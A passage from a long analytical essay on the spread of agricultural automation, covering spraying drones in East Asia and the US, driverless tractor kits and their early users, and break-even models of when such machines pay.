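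China has only about 128 million hectares of arable land, so the white paper's figure must include many fields several times. The official figure may also include some repeats, so drones treated at most about a quarter of the arable land. The official figure works out at roughly 100 hectares per drone per year, which is modest for a machine that can treat several hectares an hour.

DJI's counts of its drones also look too high. The company reported about 400,000 in use worldwide in April 2025 and over 600,000 at the end of that year. Shenzhen Government Online (2025) reports that DJI shipped just over 200,000 in 2025. The reported fleet therefore grew by about as many drones as the company shipped, which would mean almost none wore out or crashed. DJI may be counting every drone it has ever sold. A Chinese official quoted in Yicai Global's *China's First Big Policy Statement of 2026* (2026)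 put the world total, for all makers, at roughly 500,000.

### A ninefold jump in Japan

Spraying with small drones began in Japan in July 2016, under new safety guidance. The table takes the area sprayed by helicopter from the ministry's *農薬等の空中散布実施状況の推移*. The area sprayed by drone and drone sales come from its *令和４年度 農業分野におけるドローンの活用状況* (2022) and, for 2023, from the Japanese agricultural aviation association's *無人航空機を巡る情勢と農薬使用上の留意点* (2025).

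| Fiscal year | Unmanned helicopters (hectares) | Drones (hectares) | Drones sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,046,706 | 684 | no figure |
| 2017 | 1,044,288 | 9,690 | no figure |
| 2018 | 1,044,769 | 31,020 | 1,214 |
| 2019 | 1,004,729 | 65,128 | 1,922 |
| 2020 | 995,475 | 119,500 | 5,561 |
| 2021 | 956,460 | no estimate | 3,586 |
| 2023 | 811,391 | about 1.1 million | 3,295 |

The area covered by drones seems to have risen ninefold between 2020 and 2023, but the ministry changed its method during that period because it could no longer use the old one. As a rough check, if sales in 2022 were similar to those in 2021 and 2023, the total number of drones ever sold only about doubled from 2020 to 2023. Each drone would then have had to cover more than four times as much area to account for the rest of the increase. Much of the increase is therefore probably due to the new method, and a growth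 rate calculated across the change would be meaningless.

The fall in spraying by unmanned helicopters is better documented. They treated 28 percent less land in fiscal 2024 than in 2015, so drones took over some of their work from an older unmanned machine. The helicopter carries more and flies for longer, but Miyazaki prefecture's *農業用ドローン（マルチコプター）* lists it at about 12 million yen, compared with 2 million (roughly $13,000) for a drone.

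### The United States: more spraying, few new dealers

American dealers estimated that farmers used drones to apply pesticide, seed or fertilizer on 5 percent of acres in 2023 and 8 percent in 2025. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, that is a growth rate of about 0.25 a year, though a rise of three points in this survey could easily be noise. The 2026 results make the rise more believable, since CropLife reports that drone use had increased rapidly, while driverless grain carts and camera sprayers were mostly still below 10 percent.

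Half of dealers offered drone application in 2026, either themselves or through a contractor, about the same share as in 2024, when 27 percent did it themselves and another 25 percent contracted it out. Growth seems to have come from other sources. CropLife reports that dealers with their own crews had added more of them, and that competition from independent drone companies was rising sharply. The share of dealers who knew of no drone application in their area fell from a fifth in 2024 to less than a tenth in 2026.

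American drones also do a different job. About two-thirds of the dealers' drone work in 2024 was spraying fungicide on corn, which is often too tall for a ground sprayer when the fungicide is applied. The alternative is usually an aeroplane or a very tall sprayer, not a worker with a hose. The service isn't especially cheap to provide, either. Dealers put the cost of equipping, licensing and training a crew at about $145,000 in 2026, up from $62,000 in 2024. They put the monthly running cost at $36,000, up from $13,000. Few dealers answered these questions, so the increase is uncertain.

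### Where the labour saving pays

In East Asia the drone often replaces someone walking through a wet field with a hose. Miyazaki prefecture's *水稲経営における薬剤散布用ドローンの導入効果* found that spraying a hectare of rice took 283 minutes with a hose and motor pump, and 23 minutes with a drone. The drone saved about 7,390 yen of labour per hectare and cost 5,760 yen.

In the same trial, the drone made no economic sense for scattering a modern herbicide granule. Doing this by hand took only 22 minutes a hectare. The drone cut that to 5 minutes, but saved just 170 yen of labour at the same cost of 5,760 yen. So whether a drone is worth using depends more on how slow the old method was than on the drone's speed.

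Kumamoto prefecture's *自動航行でのドローン散布による水稲病害虫防除作業の省力効果* (2024) reports that drones were spreading quickly on easier land but spreading little in the hills, where fields are steep, small and irregular. Yet the time saving was greater on terraces, where automatic drones took under 20 percent as long as hand spraying, compared with about 30 percent on level, consolidated rice fields. Drones should also suit small terraces because they don't need to enter the field, while a tractor can't easily work there. Automatic flight over complicated terrain is fairly new, which may explain the slow adoption in the hills so far.

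An ageing workforce makes all of this more pressing, since a 70-year-old farmer may be unable to drag a hose through a paddy, however much the work pays. Farmers can also start using a drone without building a new barn or changing the field, and they can keep the old sprayer in case the drone fails.

### Hiring by the hectare

Few small farms need a drone of their own. An extension office in Tochigi prefecture worked out the full cost in *農業用ドローンの導入事例* (2024). The drone, five batteries, registration and training came to 2.22 million yen. Spread over seven years, with insurance and inspections added, that is about 583,000 yen a year. Contractors charged 17,000 yen to spray a hectare, so the threshold is:

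583,000 / 17,000 ≈ 34 hectares sprayed a year

A farmer who sprays four times a season would need about 9 hectares to break even, and the average Japanese farm has less than 4. Miyazaki's estimate is more favourable to buying, with a payback time of about three years for a 5-hectare farm, because it assumes that contractors charge 30,000 yen a hectare and leaves out running costs. At that price, Tochigi's drone would break even at about 19 hectares sprayed a year. Neither calculation includes the cost of the owner's time.

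Hiring removes the threshold for the farmer. Someone with half a hectare of rice pays 8,500 to 15,000 yen for a spraying, and the contractor spreads the cost of the drone over many farms. Farmers hired tractors in the same way a century ago, but drones are better suited to hiring because they fit in a van, finish a small field in minutes and can move on to the next village. A milking robot can't be shared between farms, because the cows need it all day. Manuelli and Seshadri assumed a perfect rental market for tractors, and spraying drones come close to having one.

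Some of these businesses are large. AFCフォーラム's *ドローン駆使し柔軟に対応 安全を第一に農業を後押し* (2026) profiles a contractor in Chiba, founded in 2019, with more than 30 drones. In western Japan, a company formed by village farming groups sprayed 300 hectares by drone in fiscal 2021 and trained young farmers as operators. Xinhua's *China's low-altitude economy boosts smart agriculture, rural development* (2025) describes a fleet in Anhui province due to treat over 5,300 hectares of wheat in three days. Hiring also makes the number of drones a poor measure of how many farms use them.

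Subsidies helped in China, but the recent ones came too late to have started the boom. Anhui's *安徽省农用无人驾驶航空器购置与应用补贴实施方案* (2025) dates province-wide support for buyers to 2024. The drones' short life lets better models replace old ones quickly, but it can't explain why farmers bought their first drone either.

### Pesticide labels and flight rules

A drone can't carry as much water as ground sprayers use, so it has to spray a much stronger mixture. In Japan, each product's label sets how much a farmer must dilute it, and most labels assumed ground spraying. The Cabinet Office's *農薬取締法に基づく規制について* (2018) gives figures for one citrus fungicide. Ground sprayers apply 2,000 to 7,000 litres a hectare, diluted 600 to 800 times, while drones apply 40 litres, diluted five times. About the same amount of fungicide reaches the orchard, but the stronger mixture needs its own approval.

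In 2018 only two products had that approval for citrus, and the citrus-growing prefecture of Ehime wanted 32 more cleared. Makers had to pay for new tests of crop damage and residues, and had little reason to while few growers owned drones. The ministry clarified in December 2017 that drones could use any product whose label simply said "spraying", as long as farmers kept to the stated dilution, and it looked for ways to simplify the tests. The number of products suited to drones rose from 646 in early 2019 to 1,050 in March 2022. Of these, 568 were for rice, wheat and other cereals, and 38 were for fruit, well short of the ministry's fruit target of 69.

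Aviation law was the other obstacle. From December 2015, Japanese operators needed the transport ministry's approval to spray, and had to apply at least ten working days ahead. The farm ministry's guidance also required at least one lookout for each aircraft. In 2018 the government began a review of the rules on lookouts, flying out of sight and drones of 25 kilograms or more. Sales nearly tripled in fiscal 2020, which may suggest that the rules had held buyers back, but one year is weak evidence. Japan dropped the prior approval for spraying beyond the operator's sight only in March 2026, and only under conditions such as using certified drones and pilots.

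Other countries have loosened their rules as well. Brazil stopped requiring airworthiness certificates for farm drones in 2023, according to Fertilizer Daily's *DJI Agriculture sees drone use surge driven by looser rules* (2025). DJI credits such changes for much of its growth abroad, but it has an interest in saying so because it wants looser rules. In the European Union, a 2009 directive written before these drones existed banned spraying from aircraft except where national authorities approve it, and the ban covers drones because they are aircraft.

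American farmers face a further risk because nearly all their drones come from China. While the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese drones, a trade group for the spraying industry warned that an immediate ban on Chinese machines and parts would remove 90 percent of the supply, according to AgFunderNews' *DJI report charts rapid rise in global adoption of ag spray drones*.

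## 2022 to 2026: driverless tractors and field robots reach farms

Spraying drones already cover whole fields by themselves, but very few farmers let a tractor do the same. In January 2022, John Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, unveiled a driverless tractor that it planned to sell. In November 2025, fewer than 100 farms were running the company's system. Other makers together have several hundred machines at work. Someone supervises nearly all of these machines from outside the cab and gets an alert when the tractor stops.

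### Prototypes and products

Engineers could make a tractor drive itself around a field long before 2022. Kinze, an Iowa company best known for planters, showed a driverless grain cart in 2011, and AgWired's *Kinze Adds Features to Autonomous Harvest System* (2014) described it as "about ready to hit the fields". Kinze never put it on general sale. The tractor maker Case IH exhibited a tractor without a cab in 2016. A year later, a team at Harper Adams University in England grew and harvested a small field of barley without anyone setting foot in it. Engineers stayed close to all of these machines, but farmers needed one they could leave unattended, which took longer to develop.

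Deere showed its first driverless tractor at CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas, and a heavily revised system at the same fair in January 2025. Both were for tillage, the loosening of soil after harvest or before planting. The second version is a retrofit kit, which John Deere (2025) lists for the company's large 8R tractors built since about 2020 and for the 9R from 2022 onwards. The tillage tool needs its own kit, with extra lights, wiring and a mast for a satellite receiver, according to AgWeb's *John Deere Details Model Year 2026 Updates, New Machine Capabilities*.

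It is unclear when Deere's driverless tractor system went on sale. Deere announced it in 2022 and released the kit in February 2025. But in John Deere's *DE 4Q Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the chief executive told investors in late November that the company had just started taking orders for delivery the following spring. Anyone measuring the spread of driverless tractors from their first sale could therefore choose starting dates almost four years apart.

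### How a tractor works with the cab empty

The farmer first makes a map, usually by driving around the edge of the field with a satellite receiver and marking ponds, poles and other fixed obstacles. Software then plans parallel passes within that boundary. When it is time to till, the farmer drives the tractor into the field, sets up the tillage tool, and leaves, as a Deere manager explains in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025). Autosteer, which most large crop farms already have, keeps the tractor on the planned passes.

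The new part is a substitute for the driver's eyes. Deere's current kit has 16 cameras on the cab roof, which give a view all the way around the tractor and its tool, according to Farmers Hotline. A pair of cameras can also measure distance, because a near object shifts more between the two pictures than a far one:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

If the two cameras are 30 centimetres apart and have a focal length equal to 1,000 pixels, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between their images, and one 40 metres away shifts by 7.5. If the software misjudges the shift by one pixel, it places the nearer object between about 19 and 21 metres away, but the farther one anywhere from 35 to 46. A faster tractor needs more room to stop, so it has to detect obstacles farther away, where the cameras' distance estimates are less accurate.

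Software trained on pictures of fields then labels the parts of each camera image as ground, crop, sky or possible obstacle. It does not need to identify an obstacle correctly, because the tractor stops and sends an alert whenever the way ahead might not be clear. A person then looks at the pictures and decides whether the tractor should carry on.

Stopping for anything doubtful is sensible, since hitting a person is far worse than losing five minutes, but it causes many needless stops. If a real obstacle turned up once in 1,000 hours and a false one every two hours, the person answering the alerts would get 500 false ones for each real one, and would still have to look at every picture properly.

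On most farms that person is the farmer, who may well be driving another machine at the time. In Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025), the same Deere manager describes farmers watching the live cameras and changing the tractor's speed or tillage depth by phone. Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, has its own remote staff deal with stoppages, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*. This spares the farmer the interruptions, but part of the driver's job has then moved to an office instead of disappearing.

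Somebody also has to drive Deere's tractor from one field to the next. This makes large fields much more attractive, because the farmer has to get away from the tractor and later come back for it:

hours freed = acres / acres per hour − time to leave and return

If a tillage tool covers 40 acres an hour and the farmer needs 40 minutes for the two trips, driverless operation frees 7 hours and 20 minutes of the farmer's time on a 320-acre field. On a 40-acre field it frees 20 minutes, which one awkward stop could use up. Reichenberger reports in *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* that Deere's chief technology officer, Jahmy Hindman, gave frequent moves between small fields as a reason for launching in North America before Europe.

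### How many are at work

Hindman was speaking at a trade show in Hanover in November 2025, where he also said that the number of farms running the tillage system "would round up to 100". He expected the company to keep adding users gradually and to open sales to everyone within a "low single-digit" number of years. (Deere's own target is a driverless system for the whole corn and soybean season by 2030.)

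The number has presumably risen since then, but probably not by much. In John Deere's *DE 3Q26 Earnings Call Transcript* (August 2026), an executive reviewing customers' adoption of the company's technology said that about a third of the North American sprayers on order would have See & Spray, its camera system for spraying weeds. She also gave a figure for advanced planters, but none for driverless tractors. Companies like to announce numbers that impress investors, so the omission is weak evidence that the number is still small.

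Sabanto, a much smaller company in Iowa, has more machines in use. It makes a retrofit kit for mid-sized tractors of several brands, and its chief executive, Craig Rupp, told Precision Farming Dealer that it went from no kits to between 200 and 300 in almost three years. The first customers were sod farms, which grow turf for lawns and have to mow it constantly. *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) reports that the kits are in the United States, Canada and Australia. More than 20 belong to a single owner, King Ranch in Texas, so the number of farms is well below the number of kits.

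| Machines | Work | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deere kit | Tillage | Fewer than 100 farms | November 2025 |
| Sabanto kit | Mowing, tillage, seeding | 200–300 kits in three countries | 2026 |
| Driverless planting, all makers | Planting | Fewer than 50 US farms | Spring 2026 |
| U.S. Sugar's fleet | Preparing land for sugarcane | 5 tractors | May 2026 |
| Kubota and Agtonomy | Orchard work | Pilot only | October 2026 |

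The rows count different things and partly overlap, so they can't be added up. They also leave out some specialized machines, including the driverless orchard sprayers made by GUSS, a Californian company that Deere bought in 2025. About 250 of the sprayers were in use by then.

U.S. Sugar's *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar* (fourth row) announces the largest commercial use of driverless tractors in the country's sugar industry, a fleet of five converted Deere tractors at a company with 255,000 acres. One operator at a central station watches several of them at once, and they can work around the clock. The company tested the system for 18 months and says it is trying to keep all its current employees by retraining them. It plans to extend the system across its land over the next decade. Most farms will probably need longer, since they don't have that much flat land under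 one owner.

Deere's 100 farms equal about an eighth of 1 percent of the roughly 80,000 American farms with at least 2,000 acres, though many of those are ranches. Even if each of the 100 grew 5,000 acres of corn and soybeans and tilled all of it with no one in the cab, that would be half a million acres, or 0.3 percent of the land in those two crops. A forecaster could learn almost nothing from a growth rate calculated from so small a share.

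The dealers' estimates for driverless grain carts look much higher, at 5 percent of acres in 2025 and, as CropLife reports, still mostly single digits in 2026. Even 5 percent is hard to believe. Five percent of all American corn and soybean land is about 9 million acres, which would take 1,800 driverless carts at 5,000 acres each. Nothing that manufacturers or dealers have disclosed about sales suggests close to that many. Dealers asked to guess at something rare may write down a small round figure, and a few who misread the question could raise an average this low.

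### What the first users learned

When wind blows stalks and leaves in front of the cameras, the tractor stops in case it is about to hit something. Hindman said that farmers who had used the system for several seasons were redrawing their field boundaries so that the tractor drove straight into the wind or away from it instead of across it. This costs almost nothing compared with rebuilding a barn for a milking robot, but in both cases farmers adapted the farm to suit the machine.

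Deere also found that some farmers cared about more than the wages they saved. On a farm of 3,000 to 5,000 acres in the upper Midwest, the owner is often also the driver, and Hindman said quality of life mattered to these customers even though it was hard to price. One of the earliest users, Betsy Rowland, has run driverless tillage for four seasons on 8,000 acres in Illinois, according to a profile by John Deere. A manufacturer's profile of a satisfied customer is weak evidence, though four seasons is long enough for the novelty to have worn off.

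The best-documented user is Quint Pottinger, who farms about 2,000 acres near New Haven, Kentucky. After three years of drought he sold his two 40-foot planters and the two big tractors that pulled them. He replaced them with a 135-horsepower tractor, a Sabanto kit and a 20-foot planter. In autumn 2025 the new tractor sowed 500 acres of wheat, rye and barley with nobody in the cab, and the following spring it planted his corn.

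Accounts of what Pottinger achieved differ. Morgan (2026), in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously*, credits him with a national first and writes that the tractor plants all 2,000 acres. Before the season, he had told Miller that he planned to plant 90 percent of his corn and soybeans autonomously. No-Till Farmer puts the corn at 850 acres and calls him the first in Kentucky and one of fewer than 50 nationwide. The estimate of 50 comes from Kentucky's agriculture department, and Miller applies it to farmers who plant anything without a driver. If that is what it counts, Pottinger could still be the first to plant a whole crop this way, but nobody keeps a register that would confirm it.

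During planting, he sent a text message at about 5:30 each morning to wake the tractor's computer. By six he had checked the cameras and started the tractor, which ran until around midnight. At first he looked in every five minutes. Sabanto recommends a check every four hours, and he came to trust the alerts enough to leave it alone for longer. When an alert arrived, he could correct the planter from his iPad, let the tractor carry on, or send it to wait beside the seed supply until somebody came.

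Keeping the tractor supplied with seed and fuel was more trouble than steering it. In the first autumn, Pottinger and his two employees refilled each whenever it ran low, which wasted a lot of time. They then set a number of acres per run so that the tractor needed seed, fuel and maintenance at the same time. In the morning, whoever came to work from the tractor's direction filled it up. With no driver to notice a low tank, someone had to plan the day's stops beforehand.

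Pottinger reports that the small planter covered about 100 acres a day, compared with about 70 for the old ones. This seems odd, because the old planters were twice as wide and moved faster. The area a machine covers while it is moving is:

acres per hour = width in feet × miles per hour / 8.25

An old 40-foot planter at 5 miles an hour covers 24 acres an hour, while the new 20-foot planter at 3 miles an hour covers about 7. An old planter that planted only 70 acres a day must have been moving for about three hours, while the new one had to run for nearly 14 to reach its daily total. The old machines stood still for most of the day, whether because of refills, moves, weather or a lack of drivers. So the farmer's gain came almost entirely from longer hours. A farmer who already keeps a large planter moving for ten hours a day would plant far fewer acres a day after the same switch.

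The long hours also let him slow down. When the planter had trouble placing seed at the right depth at 3.5 miles an hour, he dropped to 2.8. The field took an hour and a half longer, which did not matter because nobody was in the tractor.

He even changed which land he farms, because it is illegal to send a tractor along a public road without a driver. He gave up some farms and kept others he might otherwise have dropped. He now has three blocks of land where the tractor can cross from field to field, and he needs the road only three or four times. A neighbour with the same acreage scattered over twenty places would find the same equipment much less useful.

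### Which jobs come first

Tillage suits a driverless tractor because little can go seriously wrong. The field is empty, the tractor has no seed or fertilizer to run out of, and a farmer can fix a badly worked strip with another pass. A driverless tractor also helps in autumn, when tillage follows the combine and would otherwise need a driver while everyone is busy with the harvest.

Grain carts have a different advantage, because the combine's driver is already nearby and can call the cart over and see what it is doing. AGCO, one of Deere's main rivals, started with this job and has since added tillage. Its OutRun kit fits Deere's 8R tractors. Mark (2026), in *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*, describes the tillage version as a digital driver for simple field tasks.

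Planting is harder because a mistake lasts all season. If one row of the planter blocks, the tractor can drive correctly for hours while leaving a bare strip. Pottinger needed a second system, a monitor from AGCO's Precision Planting brand that reported seed depth and spacing over satellite internet. Nobody had designed its remote display for driverless work. In November 2026, Sabanto added support for the same make of monitor, according to High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026), so later buyers should have less to set up themselves.

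In weeding, machines took over the skilled part of the job before the driving. A camera sprayer such as See & Spray finds and treats the weeds while a person sits in the cab. Deere reports that customers use less than half as much herbicide with it. Farmers get this saving with a driver still in the cab, which probably explains why camera sprayers sell so much better than driverless tractors. Precision Farming Dealer (2026) reported with some surprise that Carbon Robotics, known for a machine that kills weeds with lasers, chose to display a driverless tractor with another company's implement at a big farm show in Iowa in 2026.

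Orchards show the same split between driving and handwork. In October 2026, the Japanese tractor maker Kubota and Agtonomy, a Californian software company, extended their pilot programme to a low tractor that fits under branches. *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program* (Martin, 2026) lists spraying, mowing and cultivation among the tractor's jobs, all of which involve driving along the same rows many times a year. Picking is not on the list, although it takes far more labour. A picking robot has to find ripe fruit behind leaves and detach it without bruising it, almost as fast as workers paid by the bin. Growers also can't cut down apple trees to harvest the fruit, as they do with tomato plants.

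### Why the combine still has a driver

The combine is already one of the most automated machines on a farm. Deere's newest models adjust their own speed and threshing settings using satellite images of the field and cameras that look at the crop ahead. They can turn at the end of a row without help, and a camera helps fill the grain cart evenly. An executive said at an investor day that this lets less experienced drivers run the machine at full capacity (AgNavigator, *John Deere highlights automation advancements, Brazilian innovation at investor day*, 2025). John Deere (2026) describes the next year's updates as a way to minimize how often the operator has to step in. Both descriptions include an operator, and the 2026 models have an added seat for an instructor.

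Farmers are cautious about driverless combines because mistakes at harvest are expensive. A large combine in good corn can fill a 400-bushel tank in about six minutes. At $4 a bushel, that is $16,000 worth of grain an hour. If a driverless combine lost 1 percent more of the crop because nobody noticed flattened stalks or a badly set sieve, it would cost the farmer $160 an hour, several times a driver's wage. Tillage has no comparable loss. A combine driver also handles rare but expensive problems, such as a stone in the machine or a fire in dry chaff.

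Even Pottinger still has a person in the combine, but automating his planting changed the harvest. The driverless tractor freed two people during the autumn harvest and let him bring in one crop while it sowed the next, so he sold one of his two combines.

### Companies that did not last

Several companies with working robots have run out of money. Abundant Robotics, in California, built a machine that sucked apples off the tree through a tube. The machine picked fruit commercially in New Zealand in 2019, and the company closed in 2021. The Small Robot Company, in England, designed light robots to map wheat fields and treat plants one by one, and closed in early 2024. Monarch Tractor, another Californian company, raised more than $200 million for an electric tractor that could work with or without a driver. In November 2025 it warned staff that it might have to shut down.

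All three had to design and build an entire machine, while Sabanto, Carbon Robotics and AGCO sell kits for existing tractors. Kits are probably the safer business, since a kit maker doesn't have to compete with Deere on engines and gearboxes or set up a repair network for them. But Kinze's driverless cart used ordinary tractors and never reached general sale, and Sabanto was still raising money from investors in 2026, so its survival doesn't yet prove that it makes a profit. The farming calendar also slows testing for all of these companies. A company that finds a fault in its planting system in May may have to wait until the following April to test the repair on a real crop, and has to pay its engineers in the meantime.

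The difference between a kit and a new machine matters most to a farmer if the maker fails, as the milking-robot maker Prolion did. The owner of a tractor with Carbon Robotics' kit would lose the kit but could switch back to manual driving and finish the field.

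## When a driverless machine pays: price, labour and farm size

Driverless tractors are still rare partly because, on most farms, the equipment costs more than the driver it replaces. AgWeb's *How Does Autonomous Machinery Stack Up Against Labor Costs* puts Deere's tillage kit at $40,000 to $45,000, plus installation and a $10,000 annual subscription for unlimited acres. AGCO's OutRun kit for tillage costs $44,000 plus $9,000 a year. Most of that cost is the same whatever the farm's size, so a farm needs a lot of land to recover it.

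### The farmer's calculation

The yearly gain from a driverless machine is:

gain = driving hours × (1 − supervision share) × wage + value of timely work − (capital cost + subscription + repairs)

The supervision share is the time a person spends dealing with the machine divided by the hours it runs. Capital cost is the yearly loss of value plus interest. If a $45,000 kit lasts seven years and the interest rate is 5 percent, it costs about $7,600 a year. With the subscription and, say, $900 for repairs, the yearly total is about $18,500.

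The driving hours depend on the width and speed of the tools. A 17-foot ripper, which loosens the soil deeply in autumn, covers about 10 acres an hour at 5 miles an hour. A 45-foot cultivator, which prepares the ground in spring, covers about 33 acres an hour at 6 miles an hour. The widths come from the model farm in Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2025), *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines*. One pass with each tool takes about 0.13 hours an acre. At a wage of $30 an hour, and with supervision taking 10 percent of the driving time, going driverless saves $3.51 an acre.

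A grain farm of 5,000 acres would save about $17,600 a year, so it would almost break even. A farm of 500 acres would save less than $1,800 and lose nearly $17,000. Leaving out timeliness, the threshold size is:

threshold = yearly cost / saving per acre = 18,500 / 3.51 ≈ 5,300 acres

The threshold is very sensitive to the value of timely work, as the table shows.

| Wage per hour | Threshold, no value for timeliness | Threshold, timeliness worth $3 an acre |
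|---|---|---|
| $20 | 7,900 acres | 3,500 acres |
| $30 | 5,300 acres | 2,800 acres |
| $45 | 3,500 acres | 2,200 acres |

An AGCO product manager, who has a product to sell, told AgWeb that a late harvest can lose 3 to 5 percent of the yield. If driverless tillage freed enough time to save a tenth of the land from a 4 percent loss, it would be worth about $3 an acre across the whole farm, or only 0.4 percent of a corn crop worth $760 an acre. A farm that already finishes on time would not get this benefit.

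The calculation also assumes that each hour of work saved is worth $30 to the farmer. But owners who do their own driving save little cash by automating it, just as families who milk their own cows save little by automating the milking.

### David's reaper

In *The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest* (1966), the economic historian Paul David used a threshold like this to explain the spread of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. A reaper cost the same however much grain a farmer grew, but it saved wages on every acre:

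threshold = yearly cost of the reaper / (days of labour saved per acre × daily wage)

David estimated that the threshold fell from about 46 acres of grain around 1850 to about 35 a few years later, because wages rose relative to the price of a reaper. Reaper sales rose sharply in the same decade.

A falling threshold can produce an S-shaped adoption curve even if every farmer knows all about the machine from the first day and nobody copies a neighbour. Very large and very small farms are less common than mid-sized ones, at least on a logarithmic scale. As the threshold falls, adoption starts slowly with the few large farms, speeds up through the many mid-sized ones, and slows again when only a few small farms are left.

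Suppose the logarithm of farm size follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the threshold falls by a fraction g each year. Then:

adoption share (farms) = Φ((μ − ln threshold) / σ)

10-to-90 time ≈ 2.56 × σ / g

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which is nearly the same as a logistic curve. If σ is 1, a farm larger than 90 percent of the others is about 13 times the size of one larger than 10 percent. Adoption then takes 51 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent if the threshold falls 5 percent a year, and 26 years if it falls 10 percent. So slow adoption can simply mean that farms differ a lot in size and the machine is getting cheaper slowly.

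Imitation produces much the same S-curve, so the shape alone can't show which explanation is right. The economic historian Alan Olmstead objected in 1975 that farmers shared reapers and cut grain for their neighbours, so the size of one farm did not set a strict limit. Thresholds were also poor predictors of when farmers bought tractors and satellite guidance. David's model is probably better at predicting which farms buy first than the year they buy.

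### The Purdue model

The tillage calculation covers one job, while Strine and colleagues modelled a whole season on an Indiana corn and soybean farm of 2,610 hectares (about 6,450 acres), with two large tractors, a combine and a sprayer. They used linear programming to find the most profitable plan within fixed limits on land, labour and machine time, and repeated the calculation for about 72,000 combinations of prices, wages and machine performance.

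In the paper's most likely short-term case, the farm pays $40,000 per machine for hardware and about $3 an acre for each pass over a field. The machines work at 80 percent of a human driver's efficiency, need a person for 6 minutes of every hour, and run 18 hours a day instead of 12. With hired labour at $30 an hour, the farm earns about $26 an acre less than it does with drivers. In the best case, with cheaper hardware, a $1 fee, the same efficiency as a human driver and 21-hour days, the farm still earns $3 an acre less.

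Driverless machines would pay only if wages reached about $45 an hour in the best case, or about $140 in the likely one. AgWeb and others reported only the lower figure, and two of the economists, Chad Fiechter and Josh Strine, tried to correct the impression this left in Purdue Commercial AgCast's *When Will Autonomous Farm Equipment Actually Pay?* (2026). Miller reports in *High-End Technology Will Enhance, Not Replace, Ag Labor* that Fiechter told a farm conference in 2025 that autonomy never beat hired labour at $30 an hour, and quoted his student as saying "We're not even close yet."

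But the $140 figure depends mostly on the assumed fee. In the likely case, the driverless farm hires 131 hours of labour a year instead of 1,536, which saves about $42,000. Removing the fee improves the result by $68 a hectare, so the fee must cost the farm about $178,000 a year, over four times the wages saved. Without the fee, driverless machines do slightly better even when labour costs $30 an hour.

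Deere doesn't charge for tillage by the acre. If the farm paid a flat $10,000 a year for each of its four machines, the break-even wage in the likely case would fall from $140 to roughly $50. No manufacturer sells a complete driverless system at that price, and an early price may not last. But the calculation suggests manufacturers could bring driverless farming within reach of large farms by changing only their pricing.

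If the farm can't hire anyone, an owner with ordinary machines could work only 42 percent of the land while still paying for all the equipment. With driverless machines, the owner could farm all of it and earn only about $33 an acre less than the fully staffed farm. Fiechter and Strine (2026), in *Are Autonomous Farm Machines Economically Ready Yet?*, therefore expect gradual adoption, in specific jobs where labour is short and among farmers who will give up some income for an easier life.

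True labour shortages may be less common than farmers suggest. Fiechter, a former farmer, recalled sometimes saying he couldn't hire anyone when the problem may have been how much he was willing to pay.

Strine and colleagues also suggest that farms could use the longer working days to take on more land. In the likely case, a farm that expanded as far as its machines allowed could work 266 more hectares with driverless machines than with drivers and earn $107,000 more, or about $163 for each extra acre. But the model does not subtract rent, and good Indiana cropland rents for well over $200 an acre, so a farmer who had to rent the extra land would lose money on it.

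### Small machines

Economists have found much more favourable results for small machines. *Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues, 2021) uses data from Hands Free Hectare, Harper Adams University's driverless barley project. The driverless tractor in the study has 38 horsepower, about an eighth as much as the largest conventional tractor considered. It works up to 22 hours a day, compared with about 10 for a tractor with a driver, and needs supervision for 10 percent of its time in the field.

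The table shows the cost, including the farmer's time, of growing a tonne of wheat on four English farms. For each farm, the first cost column uses the cheapest of three sizes of conventional equipment.

| Arable land | With drivers | With small driverless tractors | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hectares | £168 | £140 | £28 |
| 143 hectares | £150 | £125 | £25 |
| 256 hectares | £136 | £122 | £14 |
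| 450 hectares | £131 | £118 | £13 |

On the largest farm, driverless equipment takes more labour than conventional equipment. People work 197 days a year there with three small driverless sets and 122 with one large conventional set, largely because the small machines take up to five times as long to cover the same ground. The saving comes from the machinery, which costs about £273,000 for the three small sets and £723,500 for the large conventional one.

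Long working days make the small machines practical because finishing fieldwork on time is valuable. On the 284-hectare farm (256 hectares arable), an extra eight-hour day of tractor time in October, when farmers sow winter wheat, would add about £624 to the farm's margin. In November it would add only £42, because the wheat would already be late.

The smallest farm gains less than the table suggests. If the farmer's own time is counted as free, the farm earns about £3,500 a year less with the driverless tractor than with the same tractor and a driver. The farmer gets back 53 days in return, at about £67 a day, which is worthwhile for someone who has another job to do instead of sitting idle. The study also assumes that all machinery is new, while many small farms keep their costs down by buying old tractors.

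American models support the same conclusion, but their results depend heavily on assumed side benefits. In *An Economic Feasibility Assessment of Autonomous Field Machinery in Grain Crop Production*, Shockley, Dillon and Shearer (2019) modelled replacing a 130-horsepower tractor with a single 46-horsepower driverless one on an 850-hectare Kentucky farm. The farm gained $5,993 a year before paying for the driverless controls, so it could afford to pay at most $26,128 for them. If the small machine also cut spending on seed, nitrogen and pesticide by 10 percent, that limit rose to about $161,000. The model left out supervision and assumed that contractors did the harvesting.

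The contrast with the Purdue results comes from what each farm buys, since the studies themselves are closely related. Lowenberg-DeBoer worked on both, and Strine and colleagues adapted the Hands Free Hectare model for the Purdue study. In the English study, the positioning equipment and autopilot for a whole set of machines cost about £23,000, with no subscription, and let the farmer replace expensive machinery with cheap machinery. The Purdue farm buys the same big machines as before and pays extra to run them without drivers. A forecaster can therefore learn little from the favourable English results about the kits that Deere and AGCO sell for large tractors.

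### What supervision costs

Small machines need long hours in the field, so supervision can quickly use up the labour they save:

supervision hours per acre = supervision share × machine hours per acre

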